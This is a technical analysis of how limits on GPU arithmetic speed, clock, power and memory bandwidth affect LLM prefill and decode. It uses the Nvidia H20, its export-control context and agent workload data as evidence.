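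The rest of the slowdown probably arises because Zhang and colleagues removed whole cores, so the simulated chip also lost half its vector units and the SRAM inside each removed core. The vector units run softmax, normalisation and similar functions, which the formula does not count, and they are much slower than the matrix units. Cutting matrix arithmetic alone should therefore slow token generation less. The decode chip that Zhang and colleagues propose is consistent with this. It has smaller matrix units and caches than the H100 but keeps a high memory bandwidth, and in simulation it delivers 97 percent of the H100's decode performance with a power rating 28 percent lower.

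In a prefill test with two prompts of 1,024 tokens, cutting memory bandwidth by a quarter added 8 percent to prefill time, and cutting it by 40 percent added 17 percent. The 40 percent cut would add 67 percent to the time of a decode step that only read memory. So prefill and decode each depend on both compute and bandwidth, but a cut in bandwidth would slow decode much more than a similar cut in compute would.

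In another simulated design, from *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), decode time is the same at any clock above 400 MHz because faster cores only spend more cycles waiting for data. A clock limit can therefore have no effect on decode over most of the clock's range, although prefill time depends strongly on the clock.

### Larger models and production software

Most commercial services run larger models than the H200 study did. Engineers already lower the clock of decode chips to save energy. In *DualScale*, Basit, Liu and colleagues (2026) served Llama 3.3 70B on 16 H100s with a controller that picks, before each decode step, the lowest clock that should still meet a target time per token. The controller and a better allocation of GPUs between prefill and decode cut decode energy by up to 48 percent. The controller can lower the clock because the target times are longer than the chips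 need at full speed.

Lowering the clock makes each request take longer to finish, so more requests are in progress at once and their caches fill the memory. When this happens, Basit and colleagues' controller returns to the maximum clock. An operator under a fixed throttle couldn't do that and would have to admit fewer requests or add chips.

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient LLM Serving via Disaggregated Attention–FFN and Flexible Frequency Scaling*, publish the effect of known clock settings. They timed attention and the feed-forward layers separately on a server with A800s, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. The feed-forward layers hold most of a model's weights. With a batch of 64 spread over four GPUs, they compared clocks of 210 and 1,410 MHz, a ratio of 6.7:

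| Part of the model | Time at 210 MHz compared with 1,410 MHz |
|---|---|
| Decode, attention | 1.5 times as long |
| Decode, feed-forward | 3.5 times as long |
| Prefill, attention | 2.5 times as long |
| Prefill, feed-forward | 6.0 times as long |

The formula's predictions are fairly close here. The A800 has a ridge point of about 153 operations per byte at 16 bits, so a dense model's feed-forward layers should slow once the clock speed falls below 42 percent of its maximum. At 15 percent, the formula predicts that these layers take 2.8 times as long, and the measured figure was 3.5. It predicts no change in attention time, but attention took 1.5 times as long. The simulated H100 also slowed more than the formula predicts.

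How much a clock limit slowed decode varied widely with batch size and the number of GPUs, so no single percentage describes the effect. Hu and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers took 1.9 times as long at the slowest clock as at the fastest in the least sensitive decode setting they tried, and 6.7 times as long in the most sensitive. For attention, the range was 1.1 to 6.3 times.

*Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a production test. The team ran Qwen3-Coder-480B, a mixture-of-experts model, on eight B200s with Nvidia's Dynamo and SGLang. Four GPUs handled prefill and four handled decode, with 48 requests always in progress. The team tested two fixed clock speeds for the decode GPUs. At the higher speed, total tokens per second fell by 3 percent on chat requests and 9 percent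 on agent tasks. At the lower speed, they fell by 33 and 31 percent. Because the number of requests in progress stayed constant, a one-third drop means each request took about one and a half times as long.

Part of that drop comes from prefill, because the researchers had also lowered its clock. Both decode settings used the same prefill clocks, so comparing them isolates the effect on decode better. The stricter setting produced 31 percent fewer tokens than the milder one on chat requests and 24 percent fewer on agent tasks. This is clear evidence that a strict enough clock limit slows decode on a large model with production software. It doesn't show how strict the limit must be, because Kim and colleagues don't publish the clock frequencies. They work for a company with a commercial controller of this kind.

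### Capping power instead of the clock

Operators can also cap a GPU's power, and the GPU then lowers its clock whenever it would exceed the cap. The effect on decode varies even more than with a fixed clock, although this throttle looks easy to build because the mechanism already exists.

In the H200 study, Ma and colleagues capped the power of a 700-watt GPU at levels from 700 down to 280 watts. The GPU drew only 147 to 292 watts when it served a single request with an output of up to 32,000 tokens, or a batch of up to 32 requests with outputs of about 1,000 tokens each. In these cases, the caps changed throughput by less than 3 percent. With large batches and long outputs, the GPU drew much more power when running models with ordinary attention, and the 280-watt cap cut their throughput by up to 44 percent.

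On the B200, Kim and colleagues found that decode throughput for Qwen3-235B, another mixture-of-experts model, hardly changed until the power cap reached about 430 watts, then dropped suddenly. At 350 watts it was 36 percent lower. Total throughput also didn't reflect some of the harm to individual users. One of their earlier caps kept total output within its tolerance, but in most runs the longest 1 percent of waits between tokens exceeded the service's limit.

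The point at which performance drops depends on the model, the precision of its weights and the serving software. In a less controlled comparison, Kim and colleagues found that a dense model of 405 billion weights drew close to the GPU's maximum power, so a cap could lower power only slightly before it cut performance. The same limit in watts could therefore considerably slow a busy server running a dense model without slowing a single fast agent that runs on a small model.

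## What does the Nvidia H20 show?

Nvidia sells the H20 with its arithmetic speed already reduced, whereas researchers who lower a clock or simulate fewer cores reduce it only for a test. The H20 uses the same generation of hardware as the H100, but Nvidia designed it to stay under US export limits on arithmetic performance and gave it slightly larger and faster memory than the H100.

| | H20 | H100 | H20 relative to H100 |
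|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP/s | 148 | 989 | 0.15 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP/s | 296 | 1,979 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB per second | 4.0 | 3.35 | 1.19 |
| Memory capacity, GB | 96 | 80 | 1.20 |
| Ridge point at 8 bits, operations per byte | 74 | 591 | 0.13 |

Chinese operators usually compare the H20 with the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market before the H20. The H800 has the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, but its links to neighbouring chips carry 400 GB per second, compared with the H20's 900.

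The H20 isn't quite equivalent to a throttled H100, because Nvidia also changed the memory. An H100 throttled to 15 percent of its arithmetic speed would keep its original memory, so it would gain no speed at small batches. Real comparisons also involve different software, models and prompt lengths, so the calculated difference between the chips is useful only as a starting point.

### Faster for small batches, slower for large ones

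For the dense 70-billion-weight model with 8-bit weights, the step-time formula gives these results, leaving out the KV caches:

| Batch size | H20 step time | H100 step time | Tokens per second for each user, H20 | Tokens per second for each user, H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 57 | 48 |
| 37 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 57 | 48 |
| 44 | 20.8 ms | 20.9 ms | 48 | 48 |
| 128 | 60.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 17 | 48 |
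| 295 | 139.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 7 | 48 |

The H20 decodes 19 percent faster than the H100 for batches of up to 37 requests. Beyond that, its arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, and the two chips are equally fast at about 44 requests. At 295 requests the H20 takes 6.7 times as long as the H100, and the ratio stays the same for larger batches. Prefill also takes 6.7 times as long, so the H20 processes a prompt of 4,000 tokens in 1.9 seconds instead of 0.28.

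The caches change this comparison in the H20's favour. On a single chip, the weights leave 26 GB free on an H20 and 10 GB on an H100, enough to cache 39 and 15 requests of 4,000 tokens respectively. Each chip takes about 24 ms to read its full memory. If reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly, the H20 produces about 1,630 tokens per second and the H100 about 630, at the same speed for each user. With no overlap, the H20 produces about 890 and the H100 about 600. So a chip with 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed can produce more tokens in total if memory capacity limits the batch.

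The H100 is faster once the model runs on enough chips to hold a large batch. For 600 requests of 4,000 tokens on eight chips, a step takes about 48 ms on H20s and 20 ms on H100s, calculated operation by operation and ignoring communication. The H100s are 2.4 times as fast, although their arithmetic speed is 6.7 times as high, because both groups of chips spend much of the step reading caches.

### The claim that the H20 is 20 percent faster

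Policy papers often describe the H20 as 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The figure comes from *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* by Patel, Nishball and Xie, which the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis published on 9 November 2023. They wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference", and the H20 is named in their headline. Nvidia had samples at the time but had not begun mass production. In the article's introduction, they give no model, batch size or context length for the figure.

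Somala's *Ban the H20*, from March 2025, reports that the H20 has 20 percent higher peak tokens per second and 25 percent lower latency between tokens "at low batch sizes", and attributes the advantage to the chip's memory. A month later, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wrote that the H20 was 20 percent faster "for inference tasks", without limiting the claim to low batch sizes. IFP's footnote cites the SemiAnalysis article.

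The 20 percent figure is about what the formula predicts for a small batch, since the bandwidths differ by 19 percent. The latency figure is harder to explain, because bandwidth alone would make each step 16 percent shorter, not 25 percent. For large batches and for prefill, the claim is wrong by a wide margin.

Even for one user, the H20's lead may be smaller than 19 percent, because faster memory doesn't shorten the waits between kernels. With Chen's 7-billion-weight model, the H100 took 11.8 ms per step even with CUDA Graphs, and reading at peak bandwidth would take only 4.6 ms of that. If only those 4.6 ms shrank in proportion to the H20's bandwidth, the H20 would be about 7 percent faster. Chen also found that an L4, with an eleventh of the H100's bandwidth, took only 1.5 times as long per step when it ran a compressed version of the model, partly because compression left it fewer bytes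 to read.

Other single figures for the H20 are no more reliable. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, write that it offers "only three-quarters of the performance" of an H100. By the formula, its speed ranges from 15 to 119 percent of the H100's, depending on the workload.

### A DeepSeek model on 16 H20s

Liu applied the same kind of calculation to a much larger model, similar to DeepSeek-V3.2 with 8-bit weights, on two servers with eight H20s each. His main case is a batch of 64 requests with 8,192 tokens of context each. He calculated the times rather than measuring them on a running service, but the calculation includes communication delays he measured on a real cluster.

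He compares two ways of dividing the work. In tensor parallelism, every chip holds a sixteenth of the weights and works on every request. DeepSeek's compressed cache can't be split by attention head, so each chip must store and read a full copy. The alternative combines expert parallelism with data-parallel attention, so each chip holds some of the experts and keeps caches only for its own requests. The low end of the step-time range assumes perfect overlap, and the high end assumes none.

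| Layout | Reading memory | Arithmetic | Communication | Step time | Most requests that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 19.7 ms | 3.0 ms | 8.9 ms | 19.7–31.6 ms | 70 |
| Tensor parallelism with sparse attention | 12.8 ms | 1.5 ms | 8.9 ms | 12.8–23.2 ms | 70 |
| Expert parallelism | 15.3 ms | 3.0 ms | 10.7 ms | 15.3–28.9 ms | 644 |

With tensor parallelism, the chips run out of memory at about 70 requests. Arithmetic would start to take longer than reading the weights only at about 225 requests, or 670 if attention's arithmetic is left out. Sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the cache, shortens the step but doesn't raise the limit of 70, because the software must still store the whole cache in case a later token needs it.

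In the tensor-parallel case, arithmetic takes only 15 percent as long as reading. By these totals, the H20's already reduced arithmetic speed could fall by another 85 percent before arithmetic became the longest part of the step. One exception, which isn't visible in the totals, is attention with expert parallelism. It needs about 2.0 ms of arithmetic and only 0.6 ms of cache reading, so a further cut would slow it immediately.

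Expert parallelism allows far larger batches, at which other limits appear. If communication traffic grows in proportion to the batch, as in Liu's formula, communication takes longer than reading memory above about 160 requests. Arithmetic takes longer than reading memory above about 390. Both thresholds are well below the 644 requests that fill the memory.

For a single request, the main limit is the delay each time the chips exchange results. Tensor parallelism needs 122 exchanges per token at 33 microseconds each, or 4.0 ms, while reading the weights takes 0.6 ms. Liu puts the maximum speed at about 205 tokens per second with tensor parallelism and 85 with expert parallelism. Halving memory bandwidth would add only about 0.6 ms to the 4.9 ms that tensor parallelism takes per token, so throttling arithmetic or bandwidth would not be effective in this case. The delays come mostly from launching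 the communication software, and Liu reports that CUDA Graphs can cut each one to about 10 microseconds, which would make memory bandwidth matter more.

Basic tests on the cluster reached 81 percent of the H20's rated bandwidth and 89 percent of its rated 8-bit arithmetic speed. With these measured rates, the calculated times are 15 to 24 percent longer, but the order of the limits is unchanged. Liu has planned to compare the calculated times with measured step times but has not done so.

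### Throughput in production

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, runs DeepSeek-R1 on H20s at large scale. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with 4,096-token inputs, each server of eight H20s processes 16,500 input tokens per second or generates 5,700 output tokens per second. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025), by the team that develops SGLang, reports 52,300 input or 22,300 output tokens per second for each server of eight H100s running DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same design, with 2,000-token inputs.

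The prompts differ in length, and Ant Group used multi-token prediction, a method in which the model drafts an extra token and checks it in the next step. The H100 team also tested inputs of about 4,000 tokens, with simulated multi-token prediction for the output. Those results are a better match:

| Per server of eight chips, inputs of about 4,000 tokens | H20 | H100 | H100 relative to H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
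| Input tokens per second | 16,500 | 50,300 | 3.0 |
| Output tokens per second | 5,700 | 17,400 | 3.0 |

The H20 is much slower at both, so it has no general 20 percent lead. But the gap is less than half the 6.7-fold difference in arithmetic speed. In prefill, the H20 team used about 52 percent of its chips' peak 8-bit speed for operations on the weights, compared with 24 percent on the H100s.

Differences other than arithmetic speed may explain some of the threefold gap. The H100 system spread decode over 72 chips and Ant Group's over 16, and a larger group leaves more memory for caches because each chip holds fewer experts. Ant Group's servers also have half the network capacity of the H800 servers it compares them with. When Ant Group spread decode over 32 chips instead of 16, throughput at 32 requests per chip fell from 675 to 585 tokens per second, because more traffic had to cross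 between servers.

Other results from Ant Group show more directly when arithmetic matters, because they compare the same chips under different loads. The company offers three levels of service:

| Requests per H20 | Target time between tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for each H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | under 30 ms | 35 | 423 |
| 32 | under 50 ms | 21 | 675 |
| 48 | under 70 ms | 15 | 714 |

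Increasing the load from 32 to 48 requests raised output by only 6 percent, so almost all of the added load just lengthened waits. Zhang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to both computation and communication. They also write that the H20's slow arithmetic would make batches of 64 or more per chip miss their speed targets.

Drafting more tokens gives a cleaner test, because checking the extra drafts takes more arithmetic but few additional memory reads when each chip has one request. Ant Group's longer drafts raised speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one request per chip, but cut throughput from 675 to 554 tokens per second with 32. The H20 therefore had spare arithmetic capacity at the smaller batch size but not at the larger one.

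The H20, like the H100, pads its matrix multiplications to 64 rows. Ant Group rearranged the multiplications to waste fewer rows and gained about 8 percent at two or four requests per chip. Because the H20 has so little arithmetic capacity, padding may slow inference even at batch sizes where the simple formula predicts no effect. But the new arrangement also eased other bottlenecks inside the cores, which may explain some of the gain.

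### H20s and H800s at equal cost

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, puts the price of an H800 at 2.85 times that of an H20. It compared six H20s with two H800s, at roughly equal cost, running an 8-billion-weight model on the part of reinforcement learning where the model generates attempts at a task. Mathematics problems need long answers and few turns, so decode takes most of the time, and the H20s finished them in 49 to 79 percent of the H800s' time. A game with many turns requires much more prefill, and the H800s finished it in as little as 53 percent of the H20s' time.

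The H20s' advantage on mathematics is in cost. Six H20s, three times the number of H800s and with 3.6 times their total bandwidth, finished the work 1.3 to 2 times as fast. Each H20 probably did less work than each H800, although spreading the requests over six chips also made the batches smaller.

A model's attention design can reverse the result. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by the Chinese company StepFun, calculates decode costs from cloud prices of $0.80 an hour for an H20 and $2 for an H800. It assumes that both chips always run at their peak rates and that batches are large enough for the feed-forward layers to be compute-bound.

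| Cost per million tokens, 8,000-token context | H20 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | $0.075 | $0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.164 | $0.068 |

With an 8-bit cache, attention in Qwen3-235B performs 32 operations per byte, which is below the H20's ridge point of 74. DeepSeek-V3's attention performs 512, well above it. With rental prices divided out, the H20 generates tokens at 76 percent of the H800's speed for Qwen3-235B but only 17 percent for DeepSeek-V3. At 32,000 tokens of context, the H20 is about 4 percent faster than the H800 on Qwen3-235B, because reading the cache then takes most of the time. The same cut in arithmetic speed therefore slows decode about sixfold for DeepSeek-V3 and much less, if at all, for Qwen3-235B.

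### One user in 2026

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, from August 2026, shows how the H20 compares with Nvidia's much newer B300 when serving one request. The model is a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion weights. Eight H20s of a later, 141 GB version generated up to 271 tokens per second. The corresponding figure for the B300 is 383.7, or 1.42 times as many. The B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed at the precisions each system used, but only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth.

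This is strong evidence that peak FLOP/s is a poor predictor of single-stream speed, but the exact ratio depends on software. The H20 system used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens, here up to seven at a time, and the large model checks them together. On a slower layout with 16 H20s, this raised the speed from 38 or 39 tokens per second to between 148 and 174. The gain depends on how many drafted tokens the large model accepts, which varies with the text. The B300 figure comes from a separate source, so the two systems may have gained different amounts from speculative decoding. LMSYS had also tuned its software closely to the H20.

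Without speculative decoding, the speed stayed at 38 or 39 tokens per second as the context grew from 8,000 tokens to a million. Reading the cache evidently took little of the time spent on each token, so memory bandwidth may not have been the main limit here either.

A long prompt shows the effect of the H20's weak arithmetic more clearly. Four servers of H20s took 43.7 seconds to process a million tokens. The single-user system generated 183 tokens per second with a context of that length, so it could have written about 8,000 tokens in the same time. The arithmetic limit would therefore slow an agent that repeatedly reads large amounts of new material much more than one that reads a little and writes a lot.

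### What the orders reveal

Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* (January 2025) estimates that Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in nine months. In April, IFP cited a news report of orders worth at least $16 billion from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. At roughly $12,000 each, that is about 1.3 million chips.

The 1.33 million H20s in this order equal about 200,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but about 1.6 million in memory bandwidth. IFP counts chips when it describes the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs owned by the American company xAI. If all of Colossus's chips were H100s, the order would roughly match the cluster in arithmetic speed and have about eight times its memory bandwidth.

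Orders for the H20 show that it was better than the other chips available to buyers, but not that buyers cared only about memory bandwidth or would have preferred it to an H100. Demand rose after DeepSeek released its models, according to Somala, which suggests that many buyers wanted to run those models. But their choice of chips was limited. An analysis by Bernstein Research, reported by Cao in the *South China Morning Post*, describes the H20 as the most advanced processor that Nvidia could ship to China at the time. Among Chinese alternatives, IFP puts Huawei's 910C at about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance and says that Huawei could make only a limited number.

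Prices, however, suggest that customers will pay more for arithmetic speed when they can get it. An H800 has less memory and bandwidth than an H20, yet it costs 2.5 times as much at StepFun's cloud prices, and Gao and colleagues use a price ratio of 2.85. Part of the difference may reflect scarcity, since Nvidia had to stop shipping H800s to China in October 2023.

Some buyers may also have used H20s for training. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent's public documentation for Hunyuan-Large, a language model released in November 2024, names the H20 as the chip used to train it. They also found that the training script points to a cluster of recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs, but it doesn't show whether these were H20s or H100s. IFP adds that the instructions published with the model cover only fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run. There is therefore good evidence that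 Tencent used H20s for some training, but weaker evidence that it used them for the main run.

Such a run would have been slow but possible. IFP estimates that training Hunyuan-Large took 3.5 × 10^24 operations, which about 2,700 H20s could perform in four to nine months, depending on how fully the software used them. About 400 H100s would have the same peak arithmetic speed, so the H20's slower arithmetic raises the number of chips needed for training but doesn't prevent it.

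Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to tell from the orders what the chips are for. Gao and colleagues sent tasks with long answers to H20s while H800s updated the model's weights, so the H20s were doing inference as part of training.

### How much does the H20 matter?

American analysts disagreed about whether Nvidia should sell the H20 to China. In April 2025, IFP called on the government to stop the shipments. It argued that inference had become part of building frontier models, because developers use it to produce training data, for reinforcement learning and to let a model reason for longer. Nvidia also had more demand than it could meet, so IFP expected a halt to free capacity for chips that American companies could buy. Somala added that the delay before a ban takes effect matters more for inference chips, because old chips remain useful for inference longer than for training,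 and each month of sales therefore has effects for years.

In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht sets out what he considers the best argument for selling the chip to China, though he doesn't fully endorse it. Earlier US controls aimed to slow China's development of frontier models, not its use of AI throughout the economy. Banning a chip made for inference would suggest that the US now wanted to limit China's growth, and China might respond with sabotage, restrict materials or speed up its plans against Taiwan. Selling H20s would also keep Chinese companies on Nvidia's software and delay the pairing of Chinese chips with Chinese models.

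Leicht also gives two reasons to doubt this. Using H20s to serve Chinese customers frees other chips, including smuggled ones, for training. It also frees Huawei's chips for export, where they would compete with American products. He takes the second problem more seriously because it conflicts with the US government's aim of spreading American technology.

Much of the dispute depends on Leicht's premise that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model. That premise is too strong as a claim about hardware. The $16 billion order alone had the arithmetic speed of about 200,000 H100s, though spreading it over many more chips makes a large training run harder to coordinate and more expensive. The use of H20s in reinforcement learning also makes development harder to separate from deployment. But Gao and colleagues kept H800s for updating the weights, which supports Leicht's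 narrower point that the H20 is a poor substitute for a training chip.

Gupta and colleagues argue instead that thresholds on hardware fail in general because better software makes weaker chips useful, and they cite Hunyuan-Large as an example. The benchmarks partly support this. Ant Group's software got much more out of the H20's arithmetic, but its H20 servers still processed prompts at a third of the H100 servers' rate.

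By August 2025, public descriptions of the H20 differed sharply. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast episode about the reversal of the ban, the hosts played a recording of President Trump calling the chip "obsolete", while a guest called it "simply too good of a chip". Trump's description fits the H20's arithmetic speed, and the guest's fits its memory, which was faster than the H100's.

The US government later approved the H200 for sale to China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. It also reads memory 20 percent faster than the original H20, at 4.8 TB per second. Buyers who can get H200s no longer have to give up arithmetic speed for bandwidth, so their future orders will be even weaker evidence of which of the two they need.

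## When does arithmetic become the limit?

The H20 keeps pace with the H100 when generating text for a few users, but falls behind on long prompts and large batches. A throttle on FLOP/s would slow a chip in the same two situations, and also when it runs models whose attention does a lot of arithmetic per byte of cache.

### An agent that reads a lot

Suppose an agent gives the dense 70-billion-weight model 50,000 new tokens, such as a set of source files, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply. The model uses 8-bit weights and runs at peak rates on one chip that serves only this agent.

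| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 50,000 new tokens | 3.5 s | 23.6 s |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 20.9 s | 17.5 s |
| Whole turn | 24.4 s | 41.1 s |
| Whole turn if 45,000 input tokens are already cached | 21.2 s | 19.9 s |

Prefill takes a seventh of the turn on the H100 and more than half of it on the H20. If the server has kept the prefill results from an earlier call for 45,000 of the tokens, it processes only the other 5,000, and the H20 finishes the turn slightly sooner than the H100.

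These figures leave out attention, delays between kernels and the time the agent's tools take, and they assume software that reaches peak speeds. Attention is the most important omission at this length. When it is included, using Llama 3 70B's attention design and 8-bit arithmetic, the turn takes 29 seconds on the H100 and 54 seconds on the H20 without caching. With caching, it takes 24 seconds on both. Caching still removes the H20's disadvantage, but the H20 no longer has a small lead.

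A throttle that cut an H100 to 15 percent of its arithmetic speed would lengthen the uncached turn by 82 percent and the mostly cached turn by 9 percent, again not counting attention.

### How much new input do agents send?

An agent calls the model again after each tool result and sends the whole conversation each time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that the total input therefore grows with the square of the number of turns. Prefix caching avoids reprocessing most of this input. The server keeps the conversation's KV cache, and when the next call begins with exactly the same tokens, the server runs prefill only on the tokens that follow.

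*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. The servers took 95.7 percent of input tokens from the cache. In the median step, the model read 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. Over the whole dataset, the models processed 12.5 new input tokens for every token they wrote. The ratio is 12.8 in a larger second release on the project's website, SyFI's *TraceLab*.

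*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale, in 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. A turn, meaning one user message and everything the agent does in response, used 582,500 input tokens on average. All but about 37,000 of these came from the cache, and the model wrote about 4,000 output tokens. That is roughly nine uncached input tokens per output token, but the true ratio is lower because the output count omits reasoning tokens.

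*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports a lower cache rate, 86.4 percent, for a model on a company's own servers, which works out to 24 new input tokens per output token. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open models on five sets of test tasks and found lower average ratios, between 1.5 and 7.3.

The next table applies these ratios to the 70-billion-weight model on an H100 that serves one agent, again without attention.

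| Workload | New input tokens per output token | Prefill's share of the time | Extra time with arithmetic at 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks, lowest average | 1.5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Test tasks, highest average | 7.3 | 2% | 14% |
| GitHub Copilot | 9.3 | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Code and Codex | 12.5 | 4% | 23% |
| Company's own servers | 24 | 8% | 43% |

The H20 and the H100 would finish together at a ratio of about 8.4, which lies in the middle of this range.

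Real prefill takes somewhat longer than these figures suggest. On two H100 NVLs, Yuan and colleagues found that prefill took 1.4 to 9.0 percent of model time and decode took the rest. If arithmetic speed alone determines that prefill time, a throttle to 15 percent would increase total model time by 8 to 51 percent.

The slowdown would also be uneven. Zhu and colleagues found that cache misses caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new input. Without misses, the ratio in their data would fall from 12.5 to around three. Most steps would therefore barely slow down under a throttle, but a step that lost a cache of 120,000 tokens would need 57 seconds of prefill instead of 8.5, even without counting attention.

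Most cache misses come after the agent has waited for a person. In the Copilot data, the cache supplied a median of at least 95 percent of the input after pauses of less than two minutes, about 70 percent after two to ten minutes, and almost nothing after longer ones. Switching models also causes misses, because one model can't use another's keys and values. So does compaction, in which the agent summarises a long conversation to make room. An agent that doesn't pause for human replies keeps more of its cache. An arithmetic throttle therefore slows it less than an agent that often consults people, which is the opposite of what a regulator worried about agents outrunning human oversight would want.

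Caching also reduces prefill's share of the energy. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates that, for a model of 8 billion weights, caching cuts the prefill energy of a median Copilot request 13.6-fold. The KV cache then accounts for over six times as much energy as prefill.

### Speed for each user or total output

The figures so far are for one agent per chip. Arithmetic matters more when agents share a chip, because many agents can use one reading of the weights, but each agent's new input needs its own arithmetic.

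Suppose 64 agents, each with a context of 50,000 tokens, share eight H100s. A decode step gives each agent one token and takes about 22 milliseconds (ms), mostly to read the agents' caches. If each agent takes in 12.5 new input tokens per output token, the server must also process 800 input tokens per step. This processing, called prefill, takes another 7 ms. Cutting arithmetic speed to 15 percent of normal raises the prefill time to 47 ms and the total from 29 to 69 ms. The full server then takes 2.4 times as long to do the same work, while an agent alone on one chip takes only 23 percent longer.

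When operators serve more requests together, total throughput rises but each request runs more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports the best measured throughput at several speeds, for requests with about 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. Judging by the accompanying cost figures, the throughput counts input and output tokens, so only about a ninth of it is generated text. The last two columns below are estimates derived from these results. The prefill column uses the H100 prefill rate that LMSYS measured, since the H200 has the same arithmetic speed.

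| Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second per GPU | Requests in decode per GPU | Share of chip time in prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 249 | 0.3 | 4% |
| 75 | 647 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 50 | 982 | 2.2 | 14% |
| 30 | 1,388 | 5.1 | 20% |
| Not given (highest throughput) | 2,965 | – | 42% |

Doubling each user's speed from 50 to 100 tokens per second cuts throughput by three quarters. Lowering each user's speed raises throughput, which means more prompts to process, so prefill takes up more of the chip's time. A throttle would therefore hamper a high-throughput service much more than one that gives each user high speed. The prefill shares are rough because LMSYS used shorter prompts and different software.

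At high throughput, decode also needs a lot of arithmetic. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* cites 2,324 output tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on chips of the H100's generation, with at most 50 ms between tokens and a 4,000-token context. At 50 ms per token, each GPU serves about 116 requests at once. By the paper's operation counts, each token takes about 145 billion operations, so the GPU performs about 336 trillion per second. This is 17 percent of an H100's 8-bit peak, but it exceeds the H20's peak of 296 trillion. No software could reach the same rate on an H20 without reducing the work per token.

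Erdil estimates which point on this curve a commercial provider would choose. He assumes that customers value a token in proportion to the cube of its speed, which roughly reproduces market prices and speeds. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, the best choice is then eight H100s serving 127 requests at once, each at 69 tokens per second. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is 31 H100s serving 80 requests at 35 tokens per second. Both batches are below the crossover of 295 requests, where arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. If we count only the memory traffic from reading weights, the provider could lose more than half of its arithmetic speed with the 70B model, and almost three quarters with the 405B model, before decode slowed.

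Below that point, smaller batches would maintain speed at a higher cost per token, so the throttle would make fast generation more expensive without capping its speed. Users who wanted the highest possible speed would notice it least. Erdil calculates a maximum of 189 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, with 24 H100s serving one request. At such speeds, communication delays between chips matter most, and he expects that even doubling memory bandwidth would shorten the time per token by at most 20 percent when contexts are short.

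Prefill can still slow single-stream generation indirectly if it shares chips with decode. The developers of vLLM warn that, in large systems that spread a model's experts over many GPUs, one compute-bound prefill can delay the next token for every request in the group. Yuan and colleagues saw a related effect when caches no longer fit in memory. As they raised the number of agents on one server from 15 to 20, the cache hit rate fell from 99 to 17 percent, and each agent's generation speed fell from 30 to 17 tokens per second. Prefill took only 8 percent of each request's time, but the extra prefill slowed the other requests' decode. Serving more agents also caused some of the slowdown. A throttle would lengthen these interruptions, but an operator can avoid most of them by running prefill on separate chips.

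### Attention that reuses each cached byte

In Llama 3 70B, eight query heads (parallel units of attention) share each stored key and value, so the chip performs only eight operations per byte of 16-bit KV cache. Erdil estimates that about 100 heads would have to share each key and value before arithmetic became the limit.

DeepSeek's models come close to this with multi-head latent attention. They store one compressed set of numbers per token and layer, and all 128 heads use it. McCormick (2025) explains that the set consists of two parts with 512 and 64 numbers, 576 in all. For each cached token, the calculation in one layer is:

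- Bytes read at 16 bits: 576 × 2 = 1,152.
- Operations to compare the new token with the cached one: 128 heads × 576 numbers × 2 = 147,456.
- Operations to add the cached information to the result: 128 heads × 512 numbers × 2 = 131,072.
- Operations per byte: 278,528 ÷ 1,152 = 242.

A measurement supports the figure of 242 operations per byte. Hazy Research (2025) timed DeepSeek's attention software on an H100 with 16 heads and four new tokens per request. This setup requires half as many operations per cached byte as 128 heads and one new token, so the predicted figure is 121. Each second, the chip performed 144 trillion operations and read 1,199 GB, or 120 operations per byte.

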